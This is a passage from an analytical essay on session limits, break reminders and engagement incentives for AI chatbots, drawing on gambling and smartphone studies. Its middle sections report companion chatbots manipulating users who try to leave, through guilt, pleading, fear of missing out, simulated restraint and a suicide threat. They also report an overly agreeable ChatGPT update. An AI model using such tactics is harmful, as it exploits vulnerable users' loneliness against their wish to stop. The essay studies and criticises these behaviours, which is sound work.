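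Part of the increase is automatic. If a player makes a tenth deposit at 11:15 p.m., the break lasts until after midnight, so the player counts as having stopped for the day even if they meant to continue. Auer and Griffiths don't report how many cases were like this. The records also come from only one company, so a player who spent the hour gambling at another casino would appear to have stopped.

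Next-day behaviour shows no lasting benefit. The share who deposited again was 58% before the break was introduced and 59% afterwards, while the share who placed a bet rose from 66% to 71%. The break began right after a deposit, so many players must have gone to bed with money still in their accounts, which they could bet the next day without depositing more. This is a simpler explanation for the rise in betting than a rebound, though a rebound is also possible.

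The evidence for a rebound elsewhere is not much better. The study of Norwegian terminals compared people who had played for an hour with people who had stopped just before the hour, and those who kept going were probably keener gamblers already. In a laboratory experiment, 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, and those who had to pause for eight minutes reported more craving than those with a shorter pause or none. But they were not gambling their own money, and most were probably not regular gamblers. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes another laboratory study, in which 74 regular gamblers were given a three-minute break and bet more slowly during long losing runs. A forced break may well make some people more eager to continue, but nobody has shown that it makes them gamble more overall.

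### Limits that people set on their own phones

The best experiment on self-imposed limits is Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021). The economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people find especially tempting. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on them.

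The researchers tested two treatments, assigning each at random:

- A *bonus* paid people to cut down for three weeks, at $50 for each hour they took off their average daily use.
- A *limit* function let people set a daily maximum for any app on their phone, which took effect the next day. Nobody had to use it, and there was no payment for doing so.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. People still used the apps 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of *habit formation*, in which using something today increases the desire to use it tomorrow.

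The limit function reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The effect declined only slightly, and in the final weeks 78% of the people who had the function were still using limits that restricted them. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the function for three weeks. Someone who had no trouble stopping would have no reason to pay for a tool that blocks their own apps, so the researchers treat this as evidence of a *self-control problem*, meaning that people use something more than they would have chosen in advance.

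Most of these limits were harder to override than those built into phones. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions that let them extend a limit immediately, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. The 22-minute figure is an average over all five versions, so it doesn't show how firm a limit has to be. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their own stated ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect a smaller effect from an app that only offered the option to set limits.

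#### From 22 minutes to 31% of use

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This figure comes from a model rather than directly from the experiment. Because social media use is habit-forming, giving in to temptation today also makes people want more tomorrow. Removing the temptation permanently would therefore reduce use by more than the limits did in 12 weeks, and the researchers estimated how much more from the persistence of the bonus effect.

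The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to incentives, though most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger effects. Participants also chose to join the study, which took place early in the pandemic. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimate. A 31% share is plausible for these six apps in 2020, but it is less certain than the 22-minute figure.

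Participants also differed widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. At the start of the study, 42% said they used their phone the right amount. Allcott and colleagues conclude that tools people can choose for themselves probably suit the problem better than a uniform rule.

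Less screen time improved people's well-being slightly at most. The bonus raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the limits produced a smaller change that could be due to chance. Neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

### What a uniform cap gains and costs

An invented example shows why differences between users matter so much. Suppose a man chats with an AI assistant in the evening. The first minutes are the most useful or enjoyable, and each later minute is worth a little less. Let the value of minute *t* be 60 − *t* points. Each minute also costs him 30 points, because he could be sleeping or seeing friends. Thinking about it in the morning, he plans to stop when a further minute is worth no more than it costs:

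60 − *t* = 30, so *t* = 30 minutes.

In the evening, temptation makes every further minute feel 20 points more valuable than it is, so he stops when 80 − *t* = 30, after 50 minutes. The first of the extra 20 minutes is worth almost as much as what he gives up for it, and the last is worth 20 points less. By his own standards, he therefore loses an average of 10 points a minute, or 200 in total. A hard limit of 30 minutes would prevent this loss.

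Now suppose a woman is using the same assistant to finish a grant application. Minute *t* is worth 120 − *t* points to her and takes up time she values at 30 points, so she wants to work for 90 minutes and is not tempted to go on longer. The 30-minute limit takes away an hour of useful work. The net value of each lost minute falls steadily from 60 points to almost nothing, an average of 30, so she loses 1,800 points in total.

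One such worker loses as much as nine tempted users gain, so a uniform cap does more good than harm only if tempted users outnumber workers by more than nine to one. With 95 tempted users and five workers, the tempted users gain 19,000 points and the workers lose 9,000. With 80 tempted users and 20 workers, the tempted users gain 16,000 and the workers lose 36,000.

Relaxing the cap does not help much. A 60-minute cap never affects the tempted user, who stops at 50 minutes, but the worker still loses 450 points. The best cap in this example is about 37 minutes, and even then the provider needs eight tempted users for every worker.

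The ratio depends on the invented numbers, and it can change quickly because a loss grows with the square of the minutes lost or wasted. If temptation were worth 40 points, the man would stay for 70 minutes and lose 800 points, and just over two tempted users would balance one worker. The example also leaves out harms other than lost time, such as bad advice during a crisis.

If people could set their own limits, the man could choose 30 minutes and the woman could choose none. He would gain 200 points and she would lose nothing. This works only if he knows about his problem and acts on it in the morning. Participants in the phone experiment underestimated their future use by only about 4%, so most adults may know themselves well enough to do this. Teenagers may not, and the experiment included nobody under 18.

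A short wait is another way to treat the two users differently. Suppose the app pauses everybody for two minutes after half an hour, and temptation fades during the pause. The man then sees no net benefit in another minute and stops. The woman waits and loses at most 60 points, even if she does nothing else in the meantime. The rule would do more good than harm even with three workers for every tempted user. It is not yet known whether temptation fades that quickly, and Allcott and colleagues are using the different waits in their experiment to study this.

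### Do these results apply to chatbots?

General assistants probably have too many productive users for a low uniform cap. In Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants, 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some of them may chat for longer than they intended at other times, but far more than one in ten users would likely lose something valuable when the service closed. Companion chatbots have fewer users with a deadline, so the same cap could make sense there. This favours capping companion chats, as Character.AI did for minors, over limiting a whole assistant.

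No published study appears to have estimated how much chatbot use comes from self-control problems. The 31% figure for social media should not be applied to chatbots, because a feed plays the next video automatically, while an assistant usually stops after answering. Companion chatbots may be closer to social media in this respect. Researchers could estimate the share for chatbots by repeating the phone experiment with a limit function for chatbots. If few people set a limit, or people set one and ignored it, overuse by users' own standards would look like a smaller problem than many fear.

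The gambling results are harder to transfer to chatbots because gamblers lose money as they play. An hour's break protects a gambler's savings whatever he does with the time, but a break from a chatbot helps only if the person does something better, such as sleeping, and the Chinese studies suggest that many young people will open another app. Gambling operators can also use spending to decide whom to interrupt. Ten deposits in a day are a fairly clear sign of trouble, whereas someone who spends 90 minutes with a chatbot could be in crisis, pursuing a romance or doing chemistry homework.

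However, a rebound may be less likely with chatbots than with gambling, where people who are behind have a reason to hurry back and try to recover their losses. A person who has to stop halfway through a conversation loses nothing by resuming it the next day, provided the app has saved it. Fatigue and curiosity might still bring people back sooner than they planned.

When a limit ends a session, users may miss the chatbot itself, because unlike a slot machine it can remember what they have told it about their lives. Someone who is confiding in a companion when the limit arrives may feel that it has abandoned them, and the grief that some teenagers expressed over Character.AI's ban suggests that this can be serious. None of the gambling or phone studies measured anything comparable. A chatbot could also soften the interruption, which a slot machine can't do. Phone Dashboard warned people five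 minutes and one minute before a limit, and a companion could use the same warnings to finish the subject and say when it will be available again. It could also use those minutes to plead for more time, so the provider would have to control what it says.

China's rule lets all minors play online games during the same hour, and Wang notes that young players used that hour to meet their friends in team games. A teenager who logs in with her father's identity at 10 p.m. will find fewer of her friends there, which removes much of her reason for breaking the rule and probably helps enforcement. A curfew on companion chatbots would lack this advantage, because a chatbot needs no other users and works just as well at 3 a.m.

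The biggest obstacle to a limit set by a single provider is that users can switch to another service. South Korean children could move to mobile games, and Chinese children to games from small developers or to short videos. Norway's loss limit works as well as it does partly because one national operator identifies each customer and adds up all their gambling. A person who reaches a limit in ChatGPT can open Gemini within seconds, for free and often on the same phone. Gemini can answer a homework question about as well, but a new companion has none of the memories that the old one stored over a year, so limits on companions may hold better than limits on assistants.

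A limit on the device avoids much of this problem because it can cover every chatbot at once. This kind of limit also has the best evidence behind it. In the phone experiment, people chose whether to set a limit, which apps it covered and how many minutes it allowed, and most could not override it immediately. An adult who wants to stop talking to chatbots at midnight could do the same now with an ordinary app blocker, as long as it blocks rival chatbots as well as their favourite.

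## Business incentives and designs that keep users talking

Break reminders and advice to stop come from the chatbot's provider, while an app blocker works whether or not the provider wants it to. The provider may earn more when people keep chatting, and how much more depends on how it charges.

### What each revenue model rewards

Advertising usually rewards longer visits, because they have room for more ads. It can also reward the number of visits. For example, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues found in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) that the companion app HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad that users can't skip every time they open a chat, and suggests similar characters to try when they close it.

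The researchers tested five popular companion apps (HiWaifu, Linky, Nomi, Paradot and Replika) in November 2025, first as new users and then as subscribers. They counted 276 *dark patterns*, which are interface designs that serve the company at the user's expense. The count is partly subjective, because the researchers sometimes disagreed about whether to include common features, such as certain ads or rewards for inviting friends.

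All five apps have an in-app currency, which users can spend on items for their character or on more and better AI-generated content. Replika, Linky and Paradot give some away on the first visit each day, and Linky does this on the screen where it sells subscriptions. Linky and Paradot also give users currency for turning on notifications. These schemes reward daily visits more than long sessions, so a mid-session break reminder would hardly affect them.

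A flat subscription brings in the same fee however long the subscriber chats, while every reply costs the provider computing power. A long session therefore lowers that month's profit, but the provider can still gain if the session makes the subscriber more likely to renew. Suppose an extra hour of chat costs *c* in computing, a renewal is worth *V* to the provider, and the hour raises the chance of renewal by Δ*p*. The hour pays for itself if

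Δ*p* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of conversation costs the company $1 and a renewal brings in $100. The hour pays for itself only if it raises the chance of renewal by more than one percentage point. An hour spent fixing a broken spreadsheet might easily do that. A fifth hour of small talk in one evening might have no effect, or it might be the reason a lonely subscriber stays.

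The large assistants mix these business models. ChatGPT and Claude both have free and paid plans, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in the United States. OpenAI could therefore profit from a long session by a free user who sees ads and lose money on an identical session by a subscriber who doesn't.

### OpenAI's measure of success

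In the August 2025 post that announced ChatGPT's break reminders, OpenAI said it judges the product less by time spent or clicks than by whether users leave "having done what you came for". It added, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." OpenAI also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and expects that people it helps will subscribe for a long time.

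This is a better target than time spent, because dragging out a session doesn't count toward it. But it doesn't separate healthy use from habit. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT to check her Spanish homework every morning and closes it after five minutes. A man asks how to reset his boiler at 11 p.m., gets the answer, and then chats until two, although he meant to go to bed. Both did what they came for and return the next day, so by this target they are equally successful.

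Companionship is even harder to judge by whether users get what they came for. Someone who opens ChatGPT for company gets it every evening, no matter how dependent on it they become. Return visits don't resolve this, since people may come back because the assistant is useful or because they have formed a habit, as Allcott and colleagues found with phone use.

OpenAI could tell the two kinds of use apart by asking a sample of users how long they plan to stay and whether they would like to use ChatGPT less, then checking how long they actually stay. The man with the boiler would stay longer than he planned and say he wanted to use ChatGPT less, while neither would be true of the woman with the homework. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a comparison, or figures for the measures it already uses.

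Earlier in 2025, a poor measure of success led OpenAI to release an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback, and said it would consider long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

### What companions reply to "goodbye"

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of chatbots working against a user's wish to stop. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer data sets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones.

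The team then audited six companion apps, collecting 200 replies to goodbyes from each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat, though the team calls the goodbyes "real farewells" in the abstract. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them independently classified the app's reply.

The share of replies judged manipulative was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. Across all six apps, 374 of 1,200 replies (31%) were judged manipulative. The study's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish.

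| Tactic | Example | Share of the 374 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
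| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The audit does not show that the companies wrote or wanted these lines. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with popular characters. Users create many of the characters on such apps, and a character written to be possessive will probably object when someone leaves. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the behaviour comes from the developers' instructions, training that rewards engagement, or side effects of training.

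The link with revenue is also weak. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but among the five commercial apps that used these tactics, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates and Chai had the lowest. Flourish was the only app without paid extras, which fits the idea that revenue matters, but its purpose also differs from that of the other apps.

#### How long the tactics keep people

The researchers measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then had to say goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once by pressing a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

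| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average messages sent | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The study's best-known claim is that such replies raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. That increase is in the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and it is so large partly because people who got a neutral reply wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic added 82 seconds.

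Curiosity explained much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain why participants wrote more messages after the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because many wrote briefly to object. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, in one case offering to reconnect "after 8:00 pm EST". Negative reactions were most common after the restraint message, at 33%, compared with 4% after the reply hinting at something left to say.

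Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. It therefore doesn't seem to need an established bond, though both chats were far shorter than the months some people spend with a companion.

People who read the restraint or neglect messages were much more willing to quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company liable. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, did not detectably increase any of these reactions, although participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore remove the restraint and neglect messages but keep the hint.

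The experiments have two important limits. Participants said goodbye because a timer prompted them, so some may not have minded staying. The ratings of intent to quit came from people who had read two lines from an app they had never used, and people often don't do what they say they will. Nobody has measured how long such replies keep real users talking, and those users may get another one each time they try to leave.

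### Companions that resist a break-up

Apps can respond more strongly when a user says they are leaving for good than when they are only leaving for the night. Rauh and colleagues told each of their five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!", and Linky's was "Why would you do that?" These were single messages, so they show only that such replies can happen.

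In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), people who had experienced such replies described them at length. The researchers interviewed 16 young adults, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

Many of the companions ended nearly every message with a question. When one man wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved. In his next message, he asked what was worrying it. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams said the farewell conversation made her second-guess everything. When another woman tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it said it would kill itself if she left. She told the researchers she was now scared to try another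 AI relationship.

In one account, a woman's companion on the app BIMOBIMO would get angry during arguments and block her, and she then had to win him back. The app allowed a certain number of free messages a day, after which she had to pay for more. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said. The provider therefore earns money from every quarrel that lasts past the free allowance, though this doesn't show that anyone designed the quarrels.

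Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions are "designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows what the companions wrote and how users felt about it, but not what the developers intended. The worried reply about studying came from ChatGPT, a general assistant whose provider says it doesn't aim to hold attention. A model that imitates romantic partners will have learned from many stories in which partners cling, and users can also ask for a jealous or needy character. The character the woman talked to on Character.AI was made by another user, who based it on a figure from a book.

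The study is too small to show how common any of this is. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which chats to share. The study is still useful because it shows behavior that can't be seen in a single goodbye message, such as an AI companion sending notifications while its user is visiting her boyfriend.

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it, and stop ending every turn with a question. Ending some turns without a question would create natural points for users to leave. A chatbot's claims to be a real being may also keep users talking. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience tended to come before longer conversations, though this is only a correlation.

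### Do benchmarks test whether a chatbot lets people leave?

Several recent benchmarks score behaviour that keeps people talking, but none has a separate score for how a model answers a goodbye.

The most up-to-date test is *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It checked 26 models' replies against nine rules, using 969 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, about two-thirds of them rewritten. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", which are tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. Across all nine rules, Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Grok 4.7 also had the lowest failure rate on engagement hooks. The test uses messages that had already led models to break the rules, so failures in everyday use should be much rarer.

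The engagement score is less reliable than the overall score. It depends on which AI model does the judging. Pairs of people agreed with each other on 95% of the engagement cases. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, agreed with people on 82.5%, and GPT-5.4 on 57.5%. Small changes to the wording of a user's message also reversed the verdict in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than for any other rule.

Under Huang and colleagues' design code, products should also support time limits that users set for themselves. The benchmark leaves this out because it can't be judged from a single reply.

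*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in the role of a companion, with another model playing the user. Its "control" category includes coercing someone to continue the conversation, but combines this with other threats and commands. Across all categories, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, and the simulated user was trying to provoke a failure. Even so, a test in which the user says goodbye after one or two messages would probably miss many failures.

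*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), an older benchmark, labels "user retention strategies" such as unnecessary follow-up questions. All four models it covered encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries. Its 368 prompts cover 31 user behaviors, such as expressing love or loneliness, but do not include leaving the conversation.

Testers could easily build a proper exit test from the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. They could send goodbyes after both short and very long chats, and include harder cases, such as a user who said at nine that they wanted to stop at eleven. A reply would pass if it accepted the goodbye without a plea, an enticement to stay or a new question. Testers should use the apps rather than the underlying models, because a provider's instructions and a character's description can change how a model behaves.

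### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, a large companion business, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, a year after announcing its ban on open-ended chat for minors. This American procedure lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation.

In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company says its board chose a court-supervised sale after reviewing the alternatives, and blames "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" over the past year. It expected to complete the sale by the end of November or perhaps early December. If nobody makes a bid that keeps the platform running, the company will shut it down. In the meantime, chats and subscriptions continue, and users can export their data.

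The bankruptcy does not yet show that protecting minors ruins a companion business. The difficult year began at about the time of the ban on minors, but the company doesn't mention the ban or the loss of young users. Minors made up about a tenth of its users, and their share of its income could have been much smaller, since teenagers have less money to spend. The "legal" headwinds could be the lawsuits that came before the ban, and the "operational" ones could include computing costs. Court filings in a Chapter 11 case normally include a sworn account of the company's difficulties and a list of its largest creditors, which would be far better evidence than a blog post.

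If Character.AI shut down, its adult users would lose access entirely, and the shutdown would not be intended for their benefit. If the company were sold, the buyer would decide which of the current restrictions to keep, within the law.

### Will providers weaken their own reminders?

The provider chooses a reminder's threshold, wording and buttons, and only the provider sees what users do next. TikTok's internal documents, if Kentucky's complaint quotes them fairly, show that the company was prepared to redesign a prompt if it reduced use too much. A chatbot provider could end up with a weak reminder without intending to. If a team tests ten versions and keeps the one that causes the fewest complaints and cancellations, it will probably keep one that people barely notice. OpenAI said it would adjust its reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", which is a sensible aim, but a reminder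 may feel natural because it is easy to ignore.

Lawsuits, such as those the eight states brought against OpenAI, give companies a reason not to keep users talking. But people sue over deaths and delusions, and hardly anyone would sue because a chatbot kept them up for another half hour. A company that fears a lawsuit also needs a safeguard it can point to in court, and a pop-up suggesting a break serves that purpose whether or not users stop chatting.

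Laws that require only a notice have the same weakness. Rules about how the chatbot behaves are more promising. China forbids providers to continue a conversation after the user asks to leave, and most of the new American state laws require reasonable steps against designs that maximise engagement among minors. Ordinary consumer law may also help. Chen and Hiniker point to the dating company Match Group, which used notifications about supposed admirers to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. A permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission now restricts deceptive advertising by the company and requires simpler cancellation. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye fit the Commission's description of dark patterns, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

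A company's reputation suffers mostly from problems that people notice. After the experiment with Jessie, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, and others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". A reminder that appears too late or has a confusing button is unlikely to provoke a thread like that, because users don't know what a better one would have done.

Computing costs give providers a reason to prefer shorter sessions only when users pay a flat fee, and they are too small to deter a provider from using a hook at the end of a chat. At a hypothetical price of $1 an hour, the 82 seconds gained by the most effective tactic cost about two cents. If a renewal is worth $100, the hook is profitable if it raises the chance of renewal by just over 0.02 percentage points. It loses money if it annoys users enough to lower that chance, so the provider's choice depends almost entirely on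 how users react.

Together, these pressures should lead most large providers to show reminders and remove the crudest pleas for users to stay. They give providers much less reason to find out whether the reminders shorten sessions, or to improve those that don't.

### What outsiders would need to see

A published dismissal rate would be a useful start, but it needs to be compared with how many similar people leave without seeing a reminder. Suppose 10,000 people see a reminder and 300 of them leave within a minute, for a dismissal rate of 97%. If 200 of a similar 10,000 who saw no reminder also left in that minute, the reminder persuaded only about 100 people, or 1%, to leave.

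Where the law requires a reminder, a provider can't withhold it from a comparison group but can vary its timing. It could show the reminder to half of users at 90 minutes and to the other half at 100, provided both times fall within the legal interval. During the ten minutes between, only the first group would have seen the reminder, so any difference in how many people leave would be due to it. Providers should also report total use over the next day and week, in case people who leave come back sooner.

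The definitions need to be public too. For example, it is unclear whether pressing "This was helpful" on ChatGPT's original pop-up counts as dismissing it. A company could also lower its dismissal rate by making the pop-up disappear on its own after five seconds. To guard against this, companies would have to publish the trigger, wording and buttons with the results, and record each change. Separate figures for teenagers and for very long sessions would show whether the reminder works for the people it is meant for.

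These figures are counts and times, so collecting them doesn't require anyone to read private conversations. California's annual reports will not include them, but the independent audits under Adam's Law could provide them if regulators ask. Auditors would also need to see the provider's own tests, including which versions it rejected and why. If a reminder cut use by 10% in a trial and the provider never released it, that would be better evidence of the provider's priorities than any dismissal rate.

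## Objections from autonomy and from harm to users

Even a reminder that clearly shortened sessions could be wrong to use if it took decisions away from people or hurt some of them.

### The argument from autonomy

The autonomy objection runs as follows:

1. Competent adults may decide how to spend their own time, even if they spend it badly.
2. Someone who interrupts an adult for the adult's own good needs to know that stopping would be better for them.
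3. A chatbot provider can't know this, because a binge and a deadline look the same from outside.
4. So a provider should not interrupt adults.

The claim about adults' time is old. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good never justifies compelling them, but that it is a good reason to argue or plead with them. His principle therefore rules out a lockout but allows a reminder, whereas the conclusion above treats both as "interrupting".

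The claim that providers know too little about a user's circumstances is mostly right. Claude, for example, has told people to go to bed when it was morning. This counts against any mechanism that depends on the provider's judgement of what is good for a user, but much less against one that depends on the user's own judgement.

People can have conflicting desires. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving the smoker a cigarette serves the immediate (first-order) desire but works against the second-order desire, which is about what to desire. Similarly, someone may be enjoying a chat at 1 a.m. and wish she were a person who slept at midnight. Either stopping her or helping her continue overrides one of her wishes.

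Precommitment lets users decide for themselves, in advance, when a session should end. The usual example, which the philosopher Jon Elster discusses in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), is Ulysses ordering his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says later. An app that enforces a limit its user set that morning is doing what the crew did. It doesn't need to judge whether a long session is a binge or work toward a deadline, because the user has already decided when to stop.

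The economist Thomas Schelling asked why the earlier self should always win. Suppose a man sets a midnight limit, and at 11:50 p.m. his mother goes into hospital with a diagnosis he doesn't understand. He did not foresee this when he set the limit, and he isn't giving in to temptation if he wants to keep using the assistant. A self-set limit therefore needs an override with a delay long enough for an impulse to pass, such as 20 minutes. Even that is a long wait for this man, so he should be able to exempt emergencies when he sets the limit.

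#### Defaults and nudges

Most people never open a settings page, so they get whatever the app does by default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), defended defaults that steer people towards a better choice while keeping the alternatives easy to choose, and pointed out that some default is unavoidable. A chatbot's reply either ends with a new question or it doesn't, and both affect how long people stay. Some companion apps show pleas to stay when users say goodbye, so an uninterrupted session is not always the user's free choice.

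*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that support patients, uses six principles to distinguish nudges from manipulation. A nudge should be optional, transparent, truthful and proportionate, should not exploit fear or guilt, and should serve the user's own goals. A chatbot following these principles could ask "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" but would not say "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family."

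Claude's optional reminder does well on this test because the user chose the daily total. ChatGPT's pop-up is optional and truthful, but it doesn't show how long the user has been chatting or why it appeared, and OpenAI can't know whether a break fits the user's goals. A better version would show the time spent and link to a setting for changing the reminder or turning it off. A companion that says it will worry all night unless the user goes to bed would fail the test, even though the advice is good.

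A provider can also help too much. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), people who set goals with the more elaborate chatbots were less committed to those goals afterwards and less inclined to act. This is a reason to ask users when they want to stop and let them decide, instead of having the model draft a plan, although the study was not about session limits.

| Mechanism for adults | Effect on the user's choice | What it needs to be acceptable |
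|---|---|---|
| Limit the user sets | Enforces an earlier choice | A slow way out for emergencies |
| Default reminder with an off switch | Adds a moment's delay | A clear explanation and a working switch |
| Advice from the model | None, but can be insulting | Some reason to think it fits this person |
| Hard limit set by a provider | Overrides the user in one product | Evidence of impaired choice, or a fault in the product |
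| Hard limit set by law | Overrides the user everywhere | The same, with much stronger evidence |

#### When a hard limit on an adult is defensible

Mill allowed a passer-by to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later called this *soft paternalism*. It stops people only when their choice is not voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* overrides a choice that is informed and free.

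A person who has not slept for three days and believes that a chatbot is giving him orders may well meet Feinberg's condition. A timer is a poor way to identify such people, since nearly everyone it stops will be of sound mind. Soft paternalism supports intervening when a user shows signs of delusion or mania, but it gives little support to a two-hour cap on all adults.

The case for limits is stronger when someone knows that the user has difficulty making decisions. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) describes chatbots for adults with cognitive impairment, some of which limit continuous conversations or suggest other activities. One participant used such a chatbot because a doctor who knew he was "quite addicted to the internet" had recommended it. Users often shared control of the settings with caregivers or handed it over entirely. The provider of a general assistant has no diagnosis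 or caregiver to consult. Even when someone is diagnosed, impairment is rarely total, and a person who can't manage money may still know when he wants to talk.

Other hard limits need no judgement about the user. Microsoft capped Bing Chat's conversations because the model got confused in long ones, which is closer to working around a product fault than to trying to change the user's behaviour. A provider whose safeguards weaken in very long chats could defend a cap on the same grounds. But this defence justifies limiting only the length of each chat, so the user must be free to start another and continue all night.

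### What minors are owed

Mill excluded children from his principle, and hardly anyone in the dispute over chatbots thinks a 13-year-old should have an adult's freedom. People disagree about who should set the limits and what teenagers lose because of them.

The argument for protecting teenagers is that they are still learning to regulate themselves and are less able to set limits in advance. Many Character.AI users who posted on Reddit wanted to stop and could not. According to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight*, nearly all the professional and government bodies that have reviewed children's screen use are concerned about it, though scientists still dispute the evidence. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls for banning AI companions for everyone under 18 and limiting any general chatbot open to minors.

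A milder proposal is before the US Senate. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes family accounts for children under 13, with limits on time and on the chatbot's memory. These settings would start at the most protective level, and parents could review them. The committee argues that long conversations raise the risk of "chatbot drift", so the time limits are meant to address weakening safeguards as well as overuse.

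Teenagers also have a claim to information and privacy. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child recognises both, although the United States has never ratified it. In Namvarpour and colleagues' September 2026 study of Reddit posts, one user wrote that a companion app had helped them manage their mental health until an age rule barred them from using it. The Cato Institute argues that bills restricting minors' use of AI could harm minors' privacy, because companies would have to collect more data.

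These rights are a stronger objection to some measures than to others. A ban stops teenagers from asking about anything, and a rule that lets parents read chats could expose a gay teenager to a hostile family. Closing the service from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. does neither, since teenagers can still ask the same questions privately during the day. It would reduce privacy only if the provider had to check everyone's age to know whom the hours apply to.

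#### OpenAI's case for access and the experts' doubts

OpenAI compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until 18. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. A ban would therefore deprive most of them of something useful. The figure doesn't show how they spend most of their time, because it includes a teenager who checks one equation on Monday and talks about his loneliness every night. It is also an argument against excluding teenagers, not against limiting their use, and OpenAI itself offers break reminders and Quiet Hours.

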